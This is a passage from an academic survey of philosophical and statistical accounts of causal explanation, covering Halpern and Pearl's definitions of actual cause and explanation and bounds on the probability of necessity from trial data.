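Psillos's suggestion that laws make counterfactuals true raises a deeper problem for Woodward. Suppose the crate slid across the floor on Tuesday, pressing down with 200 newtons, and nobody added any boxes. What makes it true that friction would have been 120 newtons if somebody had doubled the load? Woodward can say that the friction equation is invariant, but that means it would still have held under a different load, which is another counterfactual. In a 2004 paper, Psillos appealed to laws instead. He favours David Lewis's theory, on which the laws are the generalisations in the summary of history that best combines simplicity and information.

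Woodward had answered a similar objection in 2000, when a referee suggested that he was confusing a test for causes with what causes are. He replied that for one thing to cause another is simply for the second to change under a suitable intervention on the first, and that nobody has an independent account of causation that this could merely be a test for. He also doubts that anyone can say which counterfactuals are true without relying on other causal claims. If he is right, the non-causal foundation Psillos asks for doesn't exist.

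Even if Woodward agreed to call the friction equation a law, Psillos would still ask what makes it true that the equation would have held under a load nobody applied. But the universe with two billiard balls is a hard case for Lewis's account of laws. Its whole history contains a single collision, which is compatible with many different laws about what would have happened if the balls had been moving twice as fast. Only simplicity could decide between these laws, and it is strange to think that the balls would have bounced a certain way because that makes for a shorter summary of that history.

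Craver and Kaiser suggest that individual cases of one thing causing another might be the foundation, as Bogen believes. In that case, regularities would depend on the individual causes, and laws would come last in the order of dependence. They don't claim to have shown this, and they note that the world might instead rest on fundamental laws, or contain mechanisms within mechanisms without end.

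## When must an explanation state the mechanism as well as the facts?

A speaker has to state the mechanism only when the listener doesn't know enough of it to tell that the stated facts caused the outcome. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors argued in the 1980s that what explains an event depends on what the listener already knows. Halpern and Pearl built this idea into structural causal models, where an explanation can include both causal information and facts. The causal information only has to show whether the facts were a cause, which often requires much less detail than a description of how a system's parts work.

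### What the listener already knows

Chajewska and Halpern (2013), in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, a paper from a 1997 conference, use Gärdenfors's example of Mr Johansson to describe how an explanation changes with the listener. Johansson has lung cancer and worked for many years in asbestos manufacturing. "He worked with asbestos" doesn't satisfy someone who knows nothing about asbestos, who also needs to hear that, say, 70% of people who work with it develop lung cancer. A close friend who knows about Johansson's job needs only the statistic. A doctor who has never met him knows about asbestos and needs only to hear about the job.

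Gärdenfors treated an explanation as something that makes an outcome less surprising. Someone who asks why E happened is already certain of E, so nothing they learn can make it more probable. His definition therefore uses Pr⁻, the probabilities they would assign if they didn't know about E but otherwise believed much the same things. X explains E if

Pr⁻(E | X) > Pr⁻(E) and Pr(X) < 1.

The explanation X would have made the outcome E more probable, and the listener doesn't already know X. Suppose the doctor thinks that 1% of men like Johansson have worked with asbestos, that 70% of those men get lung cancer, and that 1% of the others do. Without knowing about the illness, the doctor would put Johansson's risk at 0.01 × 0.7 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 1.7%. Learning that he had worked with asbestos would raise it to 70%. A friend who knew about the job but thought asbestos was harmless would have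 put the risk at 1%, and learning the lung cancer rate among asbestos workers would raise that to 70% too.

### Why the statistic has to be a causal claim

This definition counts too many things as explanations. "Johansson has lung cancer and a coin landed heads" counts as an explanation of his cancer, because it makes the cancer certain and the listener doesn't know how the coin landed. A symptom would also explain the disease that produces it, since learning of the symptom makes the disease more probable. Gärdenfors knew about the problem with symptoms and gave a separate definition for causal explanations. Chajewska and Halpern reply that all explanations are causal. "A storm follows 70% of falls in the barometer" has the same form as the statistic about asbestos, but it doesn't explain a storm. Chajewska and Halpern think people accept the asbestos statistic because they assume that asbestos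 causes cancer.

They therefore define an explanation as a partial causal mechanism together with some facts, where the facts are values of variables that come before the outcome in that mechanism. The coin example doesn't meet this definition because Johansson's cancer can't come before itself. The listener must also not already be certain of the whole combination of mechanism and facts. A listener may be unsure about the mechanism as well as the facts. For example, they may not know whether smoking causes cancer or whether a gene makes people prone to both smoking and cancer. Each possibility the listener considers is then a state of the world paired with a causal structure.

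Statistical connections can still explain beliefs. If you ask me why I think it rained last night, "the grass is wet" is a good answer because seeing wet grass caused my belief, but it doesn't explain why it rained.

For simplicity, Chajewska and Halpern define the partial mechanism as just the relevant arrows of a causal graph. These arrows are enough to show Johansson's friend that asbestos affects lung cancer, but they don't specify how several causes combine.

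### When is one event an actual cause of another?

Halpern and Pearl illustrate this with two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a forest. *First*, *Second* and *Fire* are 1 if the first arsonist drops a match, the second does, and the forest burns down. Either match may be enough to burn the forest, or it may take both:

Either match suffices: Fire := max(First, Second)

It takes both: Fire := min(First, Second)

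Both models have the same graph, with an arrow from each match to the fire. Suppose both arsonists drop matches. To decide whether the first match was an actual cause of the fire, lawyers would ask whether the forest would have burned without it. If both matches are needed to start the fire, the forest would not have burned, so the first match was a cause. If either match is enough, the forest would have burned without the first match, and likewise without the second, so by this test neither match caused the fire.

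Halpern and Pearl avoid this result by letting us imagine other changes at the same time. Write [Y ← y]φ for "φ would be true if someone set Y to y", and ¬φ for "φ is false". X may be one variable or several. In a given model and context, X = x is an actual cause of φ if:

1. X = x and φ are both true.
2. There are other variables W, with values w′, and an alternative value x′ of X, such that [X ← x′, W ← w′]¬φ but [X ← x, W ← w′]φ. The second of these formulas must stay true if we make only some of the changes to W, or hold any of the remaining variables at their actual values.
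3. No smaller part of X = x meets these conditions.

When either match alone is enough to burn the forest, we can let W be the second match and imagine that nobody dropped it. The forest then burns if the first arsonist drops a match and survives otherwise, so the first match is a cause. The second match is a cause for the same reason.

Halpern and Pearl call X = x a *sufficient cause* if it meets the first two conditions for an actual cause, even if it includes something irrelevant. "The first arsonist dropped a match and sneezed" is a sufficient cause of the fire, but it is not an actual cause because the sneeze is irrelevant.

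### From causes to explanations

An explanation, for Halpern and Pearl, provides the information that a listener needs to identify a cause. Suppose first that the listener knows the model but not the context. Let K be the set of contexts they consider possible. X = x explains φ if:

1. φ is true in every context in K, so the listener knows that the outcome happened.
2. X = x is a sufficient cause of φ in every context in K where X = x is true.
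3. No smaller part of X = x meets the second condition.
4. X = x is true in some contexts in K and false in others, so the listener doesn't know it yet.

Suppose the listener knows that either match alone could start the fire and that only these two people could have started it. "The first arsonist dropped a match" is then an explanation, and so is "The second arsonist dropped a match." If the listener knows that it takes both matches, they can already infer from the fire that both people dropped one. This listener needs no explanation, and the definition doesn't provide one.

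A listener who is unsure of the model considers various pairs of a model and a context. The explanation is then also a pair, (ψ, X = x), where ψ is causal information that restricts the models, such as "prayers do not cause fires". In the models that remain, X = x must be a sufficient cause wherever it is true. Neither part may rule out or include more than this requires.

Now let lightning be another possible cause, which can burn the forest by itself in either model:

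Either match suffices: Fire := max(First, Second, Lightning)

It takes both: Fire := max(min(First, Second), Lightning)

The listener knows that the forest burned but doesn't know which model is correct, who dropped a match, or whether lightning struck. The table lists every situation in which the first arsonist dropped a match and shows whether that match was a cause of the fire.

| Did the second arsonist drop a match? | Did lightning strike? | If either match suffices | If it takes both matches |
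|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Cause | Cause |
| Yes | Yes | Cause | Cause |
| No | Yes | Cause | Not a cause |
| No | No | Cause | No fire |

The listener considers seven of these situations possible, since the eighth has no fire. The first match was a cause in six of them. In the seventh, a single match went out and lightning burned the forest, so the match was not a cause. The fire would have depended on the match if the second arsonist had also dropped one and lightning hadn't struck. But the definition of an actual cause also requires the fire to occur if we make only some of these changes, and removing the lightning alone leaves one match and no fire.

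"The first arsonist dropped a match" is therefore not an explanation for this listener, but it becomes one when the speaker adds "and either match suffices", which leaves only the situations where the match was a cause. In symbols, the added statement ψ is [First ← 1](Fire = 1) together with [Second ← 1](Fire = 1).

Other explanations of the same fire don't need a mechanism. "Lightning struck" is enough, because lightning is a cause in both of the listener's models, and so is "both arsonists dropped matches". A speaker can also replace the mechanism with another fact, since "the first arsonist dropped a match and there was no lightning" excludes the one troublesome situation. So the speaker has to state a mechanism when the given facts were a cause in some of the listener's possible models but not in others. Even then, the speaker can just say "either match suffices", without describing how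 fire spreads from tree to tree.

### Paresis and Johansson's friend

Paresis is a brain disease that develops only in people who have had syphilis for a long time, and only in a small proportion of them. In 1959 the philosopher Michael Scriven used it as an example of an event that we can explain but couldn't have predicted, which makes it a difficult case for the covering-law account.

Halpern and Pearl use a model in which a patient gets paresis if they have syphilis and an unknown disposition to paresis:

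Paresis := Syphilis × Disposition

Suppose that, in a causal model, a patient develops paresis only if they have both syphilis and a disposition to paresis, which is an exogenous variable. A doctor who knows this and sees that a patient has paresis can infer the syphilis, so there is nothing left to explain. For someone who thinks paresis could have other causes, the explanation must include both the fact that the patient had syphilis and a description of the model. Syphilis doesn't have to make paresis probable, but in every case that fits the model and in which a patient has syphilis and paresis, the patient would not have had paresis without syphilis.

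The explanation doesn't account for why this patient developed paresis when most people with syphilis don't. That depends on the disposition, which Halpern and Pearl's explanations can't include because it is exogenous.

Their conditions don't quite fit the Johansson case, although they use it to motivate the definition. The friend already knows that Johansson worked with asbestos, which violates the requirement that the facts be new. But an explanation that left this fact out would name no cause. Chajewska and Halpern's version handles the case better, since it requires only that the listener not already know the whole combination of mechanism and facts.

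### Partial explanations and explanatory power

People often accept an explanation that could be wrong. If Victoria comes back tanned, "she went to the Canary Islands" seems good enough, although it might have rained there and she might have used a tanning salon. Halpern and Pearl call such an explanation a *partial explanation*. Its *goodness* is the probability that the stated fact was a sufficient cause of the outcome, given that the fact is true and the outcome happened. If there is a 90% chance that the Canaries were sunny, given her trip and her tan, the goodness is 0.9. If the seven situations in the table are equally probable, "the first arsonist dropped a match" has a goodness of 6/7, or about 0.86, even though it doesn't mention the mechanism.

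We want an explanation to have *explanatory power* as well as goodness. Explanatory power measures how strongly a fact would have led us to expect the outcome. If there is a slight chance that the forest could have burned without oxygen, "there was oxygen in the air" is a partial explanation with a goodness close to 1, but it is almost useless because it lacks explanatory power. Gärdenfors defines the explanatory power of X as the difference Pr⁻(E | X) − Pr⁻(E). Chajewska and Halpern prefer the ratio Pr⁻(E | X) / Pr⁻(E), because raising a probability from one in a million to 1% is much more impressive than raising it from 50% to 51%.

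Neither version distinguishes correlation from causation. In the barometer model, a storm is two and a half times as probable given a low reading, although the reading never causes a storm. Halpern and Pearl therefore measure the explanatory power of a fact X as the probability, given X but before we know the outcome, that the outcome will happen and X will be a sufficient cause of it. By this measure, a low reading has no power to explain a storm. Low pressure has a power of 0.9, if we give Pressure its own equation so that it can count as a cause. Oxygen has very little power to explain a forest fire, because forests seldom burn down even when oxygen is present.

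Explanatory power often conflicts with probability. Suppose a bag holds 100 coins, of which 99 land heads nine times in ten and one lands tails nine times in ten. You draw a coin, toss it and get tails. The chance of tails was 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.108. "You drew the coin that favours tails" has an explanatory power of 0.9/0.108, or about 8.3, but the chance of drawing that coin was 1%. "You drew a coin that favours heads" is still about 92% probable after the toss, but its explanatory power is below 1 because it lowers the probability of tails from 0.108 to 0.1. Chajewska and Halpern rank one explanation above another only if it does at least as well on both measures, so they leave these two unranked.

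Explanations also depend on which variables a modeller makes endogenous. Halpern and Pearl describe a television that has sound but no picture. The picture tube may be faulty, or the picture may have gone for some unknown reason, which the model represents with an exogenous variable. That variable can't be part of an explanation, but if the modeller adds an endogenous variable that copies it, the copy does explain the missing picture. Halpern and Pearl compare this to people inventing gods to explain events and doctors naming a cluster of symptoms. Their definition doesn't distinguish useful new variables from empty names.

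### Explanations that say "either … or"

It can be sensible to explain an event by saying that A or B happened and you don't know which. Halpern and Pearl exclude such explanations because allowing them would make their definition of explanation behave strangely. Suppose the only possible causes of a fire are a pair of arsonists, lightning and a campfire. The listener already knows that it was one of these, so "arsonists, lightning or a campfire" isn't an explanation. But "arsonists or lightning" would be one, and however long the list of possible causes, any disjunction that left out just one of them would also count as an explanation.

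They suggest adding a variable instead, such as one that is 1 if at least one arsonist dropped a match. Chajewska and Halpern would allow a disjunction only if the causal mechanism is the same for each part. If a coin from a mixed bag lands heads three times in a row, "it was one of the two coins that favour heads" seems like one explanation, because either coin would produce heads in the same way. "Tourists left a campfire burning or the brush was overgrown" seems like two explanations, because the mechanisms differ.

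In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) extend the definition of a cause to disjunctions. Roughly, A is a cause of B if there is some true statement C such that B would be false if A were false and C were still true. They have to restrict what C can be, because if it could be any disjunction, everything that happened would count as a cause of B.

### Halpern's revisions

The explanations also depend on the definition of an actual cause, which Halpern has since changed. In his 2015 version, we can no longer change other variables arbitrarily and can only hold some of them at their actual values. The condition becomes [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ, where w is the actual value of W.

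The standard example is of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. In a model with only the two throws and the bottle, nothing distinguishes Suzy from Billy. Halpern and Pass add a variable for whether each rock hits the intact bottle:

Suzy hits := Suzy throws

Billy hits := Billy throws × (1 − Suzy hits)

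Bottle shatters := max(Suzy hits, Billy hits)

Suzy and Billy both threw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hit it but Billy's didn't. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit and imagine that Suzy didn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. We can't do the same for Billy's throw, because we would have to hold fixed that Suzy's rock missed, when in fact it hit. We need equations for the steps between throwing and shattering to pick out the cause in this case.

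Two arsonists each drop a match in a forest, and either match is enough to start the fire. Under the new definition, unlike the old, neither match alone is a cause, because the forest would still burn with the other match dropped, as it actually was. Only the two together are a cause. If we kept the old conditions for an explanation, a listener would have to hear about both arsonists, either that both dropped matches or that only one did, which is more than the listener should need.

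Halpern therefore changed the conditions for an explanation too. Halpern (2024), in *Mathematical Explanations*, restates the version from his 2016 book, in which the listener's possibilities may include situations where the outcome doesn't happen. An explanation must now meet two main requirements:

- In every situation the listener considers possible, making the stated facts true would bring about the outcome.
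- Wherever the stated facts and the outcome are both true, at least one of the facts is part of a cause.

As before, the explanation can't include anything superfluous, and it and the outcome must both be true in at least one possible situation. It no longer has to be new to the listener, although Halpern calls it trivial if the listener already knows it.

Causes and explanations differ here. When both matches fall and either is enough to produce the outcome, the cause is the two matches together, but each match alone is an explanation. When the outcome requires both, each match is a cause by itself, but the explanation has to mention both.

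These conditions don't give causal information a separate place in the explanation. Halpern and Pass note that we can treat uncertainty about the model as uncertainty about the context, by adding an exogenous variable that determines which equations hold. In the forest, we might replace "either match suffices" with "the wood was dry", since Halpern suggests that wet wood could be the reason a fire needs two sources. If *Dry* is an endogenous variable, one equation covers both models:

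Fire := max(Lightning, Dry × max(First, Second), min(First, Second))

"The wood was dry and the first arsonist dropped a match" then meets the new conditions, though neither half does alone. The mechanism has become a fact, but the listener must now know the larger equation, which describes how dryness affects the number of matches needed. A modeller can always turn one piece of a mechanism into a fact this way, but only by relying on another equation.

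A listener who knows the mechanism may still fail to apply it. McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, report that Borner raises this kind of objection to Halpern's revised conditions for an explanation. Suppose lightning can start a fire, and so can a dropped match if someone has spilled benzine. The listener knows that lightning struck and that anyone who dropped a match would have spilled benzine first. Halpern's conditions count "someone dropped a match" as an explanation, because the listener could deduce that benzine was spilled. Borner thinks it unrealistic to expect people to deduce everything that follows from what they know. His definition lets a speaker leave out only what the listener is already certain of, so the explanation has to mention both the match and the benzine.

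McAreavey and Liu also find that Halpern and Pearl's original conditions, when combined with Halpern's later definition of a cause, produce explanations with irrelevant additions, such as "lightning struck and nobody dropped a match". Under the original definition of a cause, lightning is a sufficient cause whatever happened to the match, so the addition would be superfluous.

### What "because" tells the listener

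Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, start from what a speaker does for a listener. They keep only one of Halpern and Pearl's conditions, that the listener knows the outcome happened. They count "E because X" as true if X was an actual cause of E. They judge how good an explanation is by how much it helps the listener achieve their goals, which may be as general as learning how to change similar outcomes.

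In one of their examples, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob knows about the thatch and the drought but not how fires start. He considers four possibilities: only thatch matters, only drought matters, a fire needs both, or either is enough. Alice tells him that the house burned because it had a thatched roof. Bob already knew about the roof, so on Halpern and Pearl's conditions she has explained nothing. But the word "because" rules out the possibility that only drought matters. If Bob has a thatched roof himself, he now knows that it is a danger. "Because there was a drought" would have ruled out the possibility that only thatch matters, but left open whether thatch matters at all.

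A speaker can also convey part of a mechanism by leaving something out. Suppose Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he forgot last week, and Charlie is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is a cause, but not whether forgetting the birthday is one too. If Alice has time to mention only one cause and says "because you were late", Bob can infer that forgetting the birthday was not a cause, since she would otherwise have mentioned it.

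Listeners can infer how causes combine from which cause a speaker mentions. Suppose that one house in ten has a thatched roof and half of all summers have a drought. If a fire requires both, changing the roof makes a difference in the half of cases with a drought, while changing the drought makes a difference only in the tenth with thatch, so a helpful speaker will mention the roof. If either is enough, changing the roof makes a difference only in the half of cases without a drought, while changing the drought makes a difference in the nine-tenths without thatch, so the speaker will mention the drought. Harding and colleagues cite experiments in which people preferred to mention the rarer cause when an outcome required both and the more common one when either was enough. In other experiments, listeners used this pattern to infer whether an outcome required both causes or either was enough.

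This account weakens the claim that a speaker must state the mechanism, since the word "because" already conveys some of it. But the listener has to trust the speaker that the fact was a cause, whereas Halpern and Pearl want the listener to be able to see this directly. Suppose a speaker says that the forest burned because the first arsonist dropped a match. Six of the seven situations in the table remain possible. In four of them either match is enough to burn the forest, and in the other two both are needed. The listener now knows that the match was a cause, but not whether stopping the second arsonist could have saved the forest.

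## Can models with the same average effects explain one case differently?

Two models can predict the same result for every experiment and still give different answers about whether a cause made the difference in a single case. A perfect trial shows how common an outcome is with and without the cause, but nobody can observe the same person both ways. Statisticians can therefore usually give only a range for the probability that the cause was necessary for the outcome. Knowing the steps between cause and outcome narrows this range, though often by less than expected. Some statisticians doubt that questions about single cases have definite answers.

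### One trial, two models

Imagine a trial in which researchers toss a coin to decide who takes a drug. Half of the patients who take it recover, and so do half of those who don't. *Drug* and *Recovery* are 1 for yes and 0 for no. U, which is equally likely to be 1 or 0, stands for everything else that affects recovery. At least two models fit these results:

No effect: Recovery := U

Mixed effect: Recovery := Drug if U = 1, and 1 − Drug if U = 0

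In the no-effect model, the drug does nothing. In the mixed-effect model, it cures half the patients and stops the other half from recovering, so the average effect is zero.

| Patients | No effect: with the drug | No effect: without it | Mixed effect: with the drug | Mixed effect: without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 1 | Recover | Recover | Recover | Stay ill |
| U = 0 | Stay ill | Stay ill | Stay ill | Recover |

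Suppose that Maria took the drug and recovered. In both models, her U must be 1. She would have recovered anyway if the no-effect model is true, but not if the mixed-effect model is. The *probability of necessity* is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur:

PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

Here X is the cause, Y is the outcome and Y₀ is the value Y would have without the cause. For Maria, PN is 0 in the no-effect model and 1 in the mixed-effect model. If some patients follow one model and some the other, PN can take any value between 0 and 1. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses the same pair of models for a patient who took a treatment and died. The treatment caused the death in only one of the models.

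A larger trial would not help, because the problem isn't sampling error. Giving Maria the drug during one illness and withholding it during the next would help only if her U stayed the same. Dawid and Musio (2021) point out in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* that such a variable normally includes things that change from one occasion to another.

If U is a gene, a trial that tested for it would show that the drug cures everyone with one version of the gene and harms everyone with the other. The researchers would then know that the drug had cured Maria, even without testing her, because only people with the first version recover when they take it.

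### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. *Association* questions ask what we can infer from one observation about another, such as what we can infer about a disease from a symptom. *Intervention* questions ask what would happen if somebody acted, such as whether taking aspirin will cure a headache. *Counterfactual* questions ask what would have happened in a case whose outcome we already know, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped the headache.

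A drug can look beneficial in patient records even if giving it to everybody would lower survival. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an imaginary drug that helps patients who have a natural resistance to a disease and harms the rest. Doctors give it mainly to patients with high blood pressure, all of whom are resistant. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if everybody took it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. Of the untreated patients who died, only about 2% would have lived if they had taken the drug, so the doctors were right to withhold it from nearly all of them.

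That 2% comes from the model's full equations, and there is generally no way to obtain such figures from the lower levels alone. In their *causal hierarchy theorem*, Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the answers at one level almost never determine all the answers at a higher level. "Almost never" means that a model picked at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models has zero probability of being an exception.

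There are exceptions. If every patient recovers with a drug and nobody recovers without it, the trial results also show what would have happened to each patient if their treatment had been different. Engineers deliberately build systems like this, such as a working toaster, whose rack moves whenever its lever does. The theorem is about the range of possible models, so we can't infer from it how often the systems people study are exceptions.

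Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, add that data can't establish that a system is one of the exceptions. Any assumption that would generally let us calculate counterfactual probabilities from experiments is statistically unverifiable, even if we know the order in which the variables occur. Wang and colleagues explain that the difficulty arises because counterfactual quantities depend on how a person's outcomes with and without the treatment are related. A randomised trial shows only one of these outcomes for each person.

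### What the two rates can show

Even so, a trial can rule out many values of PN. Suppose that in a randomised trial so large that we can ignore chance, 30% of people who take a drug get a headache, compared with 12% of people who don't. Anna took the drug and got a headache. There are four kinds of people, and the results are consistent with different numbers of each. The table shows the two extremes for every 100 people.

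| When do they get a headache? | The drug never prevents headaches | The drug prevents as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Only with the drug | 18 | 30 |
| With or without it | 12 | 0 |
| Only without the drug | 0 | 12 |
| Never | 70 | 58 |

In both columns, 30 people get a headache with the drug and 12 without it. Anna is one of the 30. At most 12 of them would have had a headache anyway, so the drug was necessary for at least 18, and PN is at least 18/30 = 0.6. If none of the 30 would have had a headache without the drug, then the drug causes all 30 headaches and prevents headaches in 12 other people, so PN is 1.

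For a randomised cause, let p₁ be the rate of the outcome with the cause and p₀ the rate without it. Then:

max(0, p₁ − p₀)/p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)/p₁

Tian and Pearl (2013) show in *Probabilities of Causation*, written in 2000, that these bounds are the best possible without further data or assumptions. The upper bound falls below 1 if the outcome is common. Suppose the outcome occurs in 80% of people with the cause and 60% of people without it. Only 40 people in 100 would avoid the outcome without the cause, so the cause was necessary for at most 40 of the 80 who have the outcome with it. PN is then between 0.25 and 0.5.

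If the outcome never occurs without the cause, as paresis never occurs without syphilis, the probability of necessity (PN) is exactly 1, even if nobody knows how the cause works.

The lower bound also matters in court because it equals 1 − p₀/p₁, which exceeds one half whenever the cause more than doubles the risk. Tian and Pearl report that courts have often used a doubled risk as a criterion for legal responsibility, since civil cases require only that a claim be more probable than not. But a smaller increase doesn't show that the cause was probably unnecessary. With rates of 30% and 20%, for example, PN could be anywhere from one third to 1.

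Assumptions about individuals can narrow the range. If we assume that the drug never prevents a headache, which is called *monotonicity*, then only the first column of numbers in the table is possible and PN is exactly 0.6. That assumption would be doubtful for a drug that also relieves some kinds of pain.

A weaker assumption is that people who would get headaches without the drug are at least as likely as others to get them with it. Then at least 30% of the 12 people, or 3.6, would get a headache either way, so the drug was necessary for at most 26.4 of the 30, and PN is between 0.6 and 0.88. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) extends PN to outcomes measured on a continuous scale and finds that assuming this kind of positive dependence can substantially narrow those bounds as well.

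*Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) gives formulas for causes and outcomes with many possible values, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) considers what researchers can conclude when they know only part of the causal graph. Exact answers still require assumptions. For example, *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024), which deals with outcomes with ordered grades, obtains exact values from an assumption that, as the paper acknowledges, data cannot validate.

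### Adding records of what people chose

A trial can reveal more when combined with records of people who chose for themselves whether to take a treatment. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over the death of a man who had taken a painkiller. In a trial of the drug, 16 of every 1,000 people who received it died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who didn't. The trial alone gives a lower bound of only 2/16, or 0.125, on the probability that the drug caused his death.

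The records cover 2,000 people who decided for themselves whether to take the drug. Of the 1,000 who took it, 2 died, and of the 1,000 who avoided it, 28 died. According to the trial, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if none of them had taken the drug. The 28 who avoided it and died account for all of those deaths. Everyone who took the drug, including Mr A, would therefore have survived without it, so PN is 1.

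The argument is valid, but the result is very sensitive to the figures. Suppose 15 in every 1,000 people in the trial had died without the drug, instead of 14. Then 30 of the 2,000 would have died without it, including two of those who took it. They could be the same two who actually died, so the lower bound drops from 1 to 0. The argument also requires the people in the trial to resemble the people in the records.

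### Do intermediate steps help?

Another approach is to look at what happened between the cause and the outcome. Political scientists call this *process tracing*. They might ask whether voters received a message about corruption, understood it, believed it and changed how they voted. The more of these steps researchers confirm, the stronger the case seems that the message changed what politicians did.

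In *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019) calculated how much evidence about intermediate steps can add under favourable conditions. They assumed that the cause acts through a single chain of yes-or-no steps and that experiments have established the probabilities for each step. In their example, a medicine raises the share of healthy schoolchildren from one third to two thirds. Ann took it and is healthy, so the probability that she would not have been healthy without it (PN) is between 0.5 and 1. If the chain has infinitely many similar steps and each went as expected for Ann, the lower bound rises only to 0.58.

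This is because the original question comes up again at each step. We may see that a step occurred, but not whether it would have occurred without the step before. Dawid and colleagues prove that, in such a chain, PN for the whole is the product of the PNs for the observed steps. Using smaller steps leaves less doubt about each one but means multiplying more PNs. The gain depends on the rates. For Anna's headache, the same formulas raise the lower bound on PN from 0.6 to 0.78.

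A single well-chosen step can do better. Suppose children can get the medicine only by prescription, and half of those with a prescription take it. Everyone who takes it is healthy, as are a third of the others. Prescriptions then raise the share of healthy children from one third to two thirds, as before. The probability that Ann's prescription was necessary for her health is 2/3 if she took the medicine, because a third of children are healthy without it, and 0 if she didn't.

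No evidence about the steps of a chain can raise the lower bound above 2/3 in this example. In general, the limit is the share of people who would avoid the outcome without the cause, which is 0.88 for Anna. Even if a blood test found a substance that only the drug produces and that always causes a headache, there would be a 12% chance that she would have had a headache that day without the drug. Evidence about steps can therefore rule out a cause, but it usually can't prove that the cause was necessary.

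Which step the researchers check also matters. Dawid and colleagues imagine a row of 121 dominoes, where each domino after the first has a 99.5% chance of falling if the one before it falls and a 0.5% chance if it doesn't. If the first and last are both down, the lower bound on the probability that the first fall was necessary for the last is about 46%. Learning that the second domino fell hardly changes this, because we expected it to fall. Learning that the middle one fell raises the bound to just over 50%.

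Facts about the person often help more than facts about the steps. Suppose that 12% of people get a headache every day without the drug and the rest never do. If Anna is one of those who never do, PN is 1. Her headache diary would then be more useful than a complete account of how the drug acts in the body. Dawid and colleagues likewise conclude that knowing the conditions under which a cause works typically narrows the bounds more than knowing the steps.

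This limits the claim that explaining a single case requires a mechanism. The trial doesn't show how Anna's own outcome depends on the drug, but a structural equation with its noise term would. Describing the process in her body helps only as far as it reveals that dependence.

### Effects of causes and causes of effects

Statisticians distinguish the *effects of causes*, or what a treatment would do, from the *causes of effects*, or what was responsible for an outcome. John Stuart Mill drew this distinction in 1843. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) reports that he considered the effects of causes "far more accessible to our study". The statistician Paul Holland took a similar view in 1986. He thought looking for the causes of effects was worthwhile, but that a theory of causation should begin with the effects of causes, partly because what we regard as the cause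 of something may change as we learn more.

Philip Dawid has taken this argument furthest, starting with a paper in 2000. Someone deciding whether to take a drug needs to know only the chance of a headache with it and the chance without it, and experiments can provide both. A model that gives each person a fixed pair of outcomes, one with the drug and one without, also implies a correlation between the two, which no experiment can estimate. Dawid and Musio warn that people who use such models may assume every well-formed formula is meaningful when it may not be.

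Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, accepts that some form of counterfactual reasoning seems unavoidable when we study the causes of effects. Dawid and Musio discuss a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that the drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. If a woman took the drug and became diabetic, we already know that both events happened. We are uncertain only about how they are related, and a forecast can't resolve that.

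Dawid and Musio are concerned that the alternative to what happened is often unclear. One could compare a daily dose of 80 milligrams with no drug, or with 40 milligrams. The choice is harder in lawsuits where American states have sought to recover the extra health costs caused by tobacco companies' silence about the dangers of smoking. If the companies had spoken out, people might have smoked less and lived longer, and their care might then have cost the states more. The states' claim seems to require a comparison with a world in which people were healthier but lived no longer. Dawid and Musio regard the choice of what to keep the same as "a matter of imagination rather than science".

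Dawid has also proposed models in which the outcome still depends partly on chance after we fix everything that the actual and imagined cases share. Suppose Maria's recovery was like a coin toss, and the imagined case without the drug would have had its own independent toss. The probability that she would not have recovered without the drug is then 0.5, which differs from the probabilities given by both the no-effect and the mixed-effect models. We can't tell from the trial which of the three models is correct.

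Bareinboim and colleagues reply to this kind of scepticism that once a structural causal model describes a system, every counterfactual question about it has an answer, even if no one can discover it. This shows that PN is meaningful for anyone who accepts that a function and a definite value of U determine each outcome. But it won't persuade Dawid, who considers such determinism implausible in most settings.

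Tian and Pearl's more practical reply is that some counterfactuals can guide decisions. In their example, Mr B chose to avoid the painkiller, survived, and now wonders whether to start taking it. His choice and survival make him different from the typical person in the trial. Their bounds put his risk of death from switching between 0.2% and 3.1%. Researchers could measure that risk directly by giving the drug to a random sample of people like him. This assumes that a person's susceptibility stays the same between his earlier choice and the one he is considering.

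Under the same assumption, researchers could measure PN for headaches. They would take people who got a headache on the drug, withhold the drug the next time and count how many stayed well. Giving the drug twice would partly test the assumption, since the same people should get headaches both times. No such test is possible for a death, or for an outcome that varies by chance from one occasion to the next.

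## How do statisticians divide an outcome among mechanisms?

A trial can show a drug's average effect even if it can't show whether the drug cured Maria. Statisticians have methods for dividing such an average among the mechanisms behind it. *Mediation analysis* separates the part of an effect that passes through a chosen mediator from the part that doesn't. *Change attribution* divides the difference between two periods or groups among the mechanisms that differ between them. Both methods have to estimate what would happen under combinations of mechanisms that never occur. Both also need a rule from outside the data for dividing the mechanisms' joint effects among them.

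### Why statisticians ask for mechanisms

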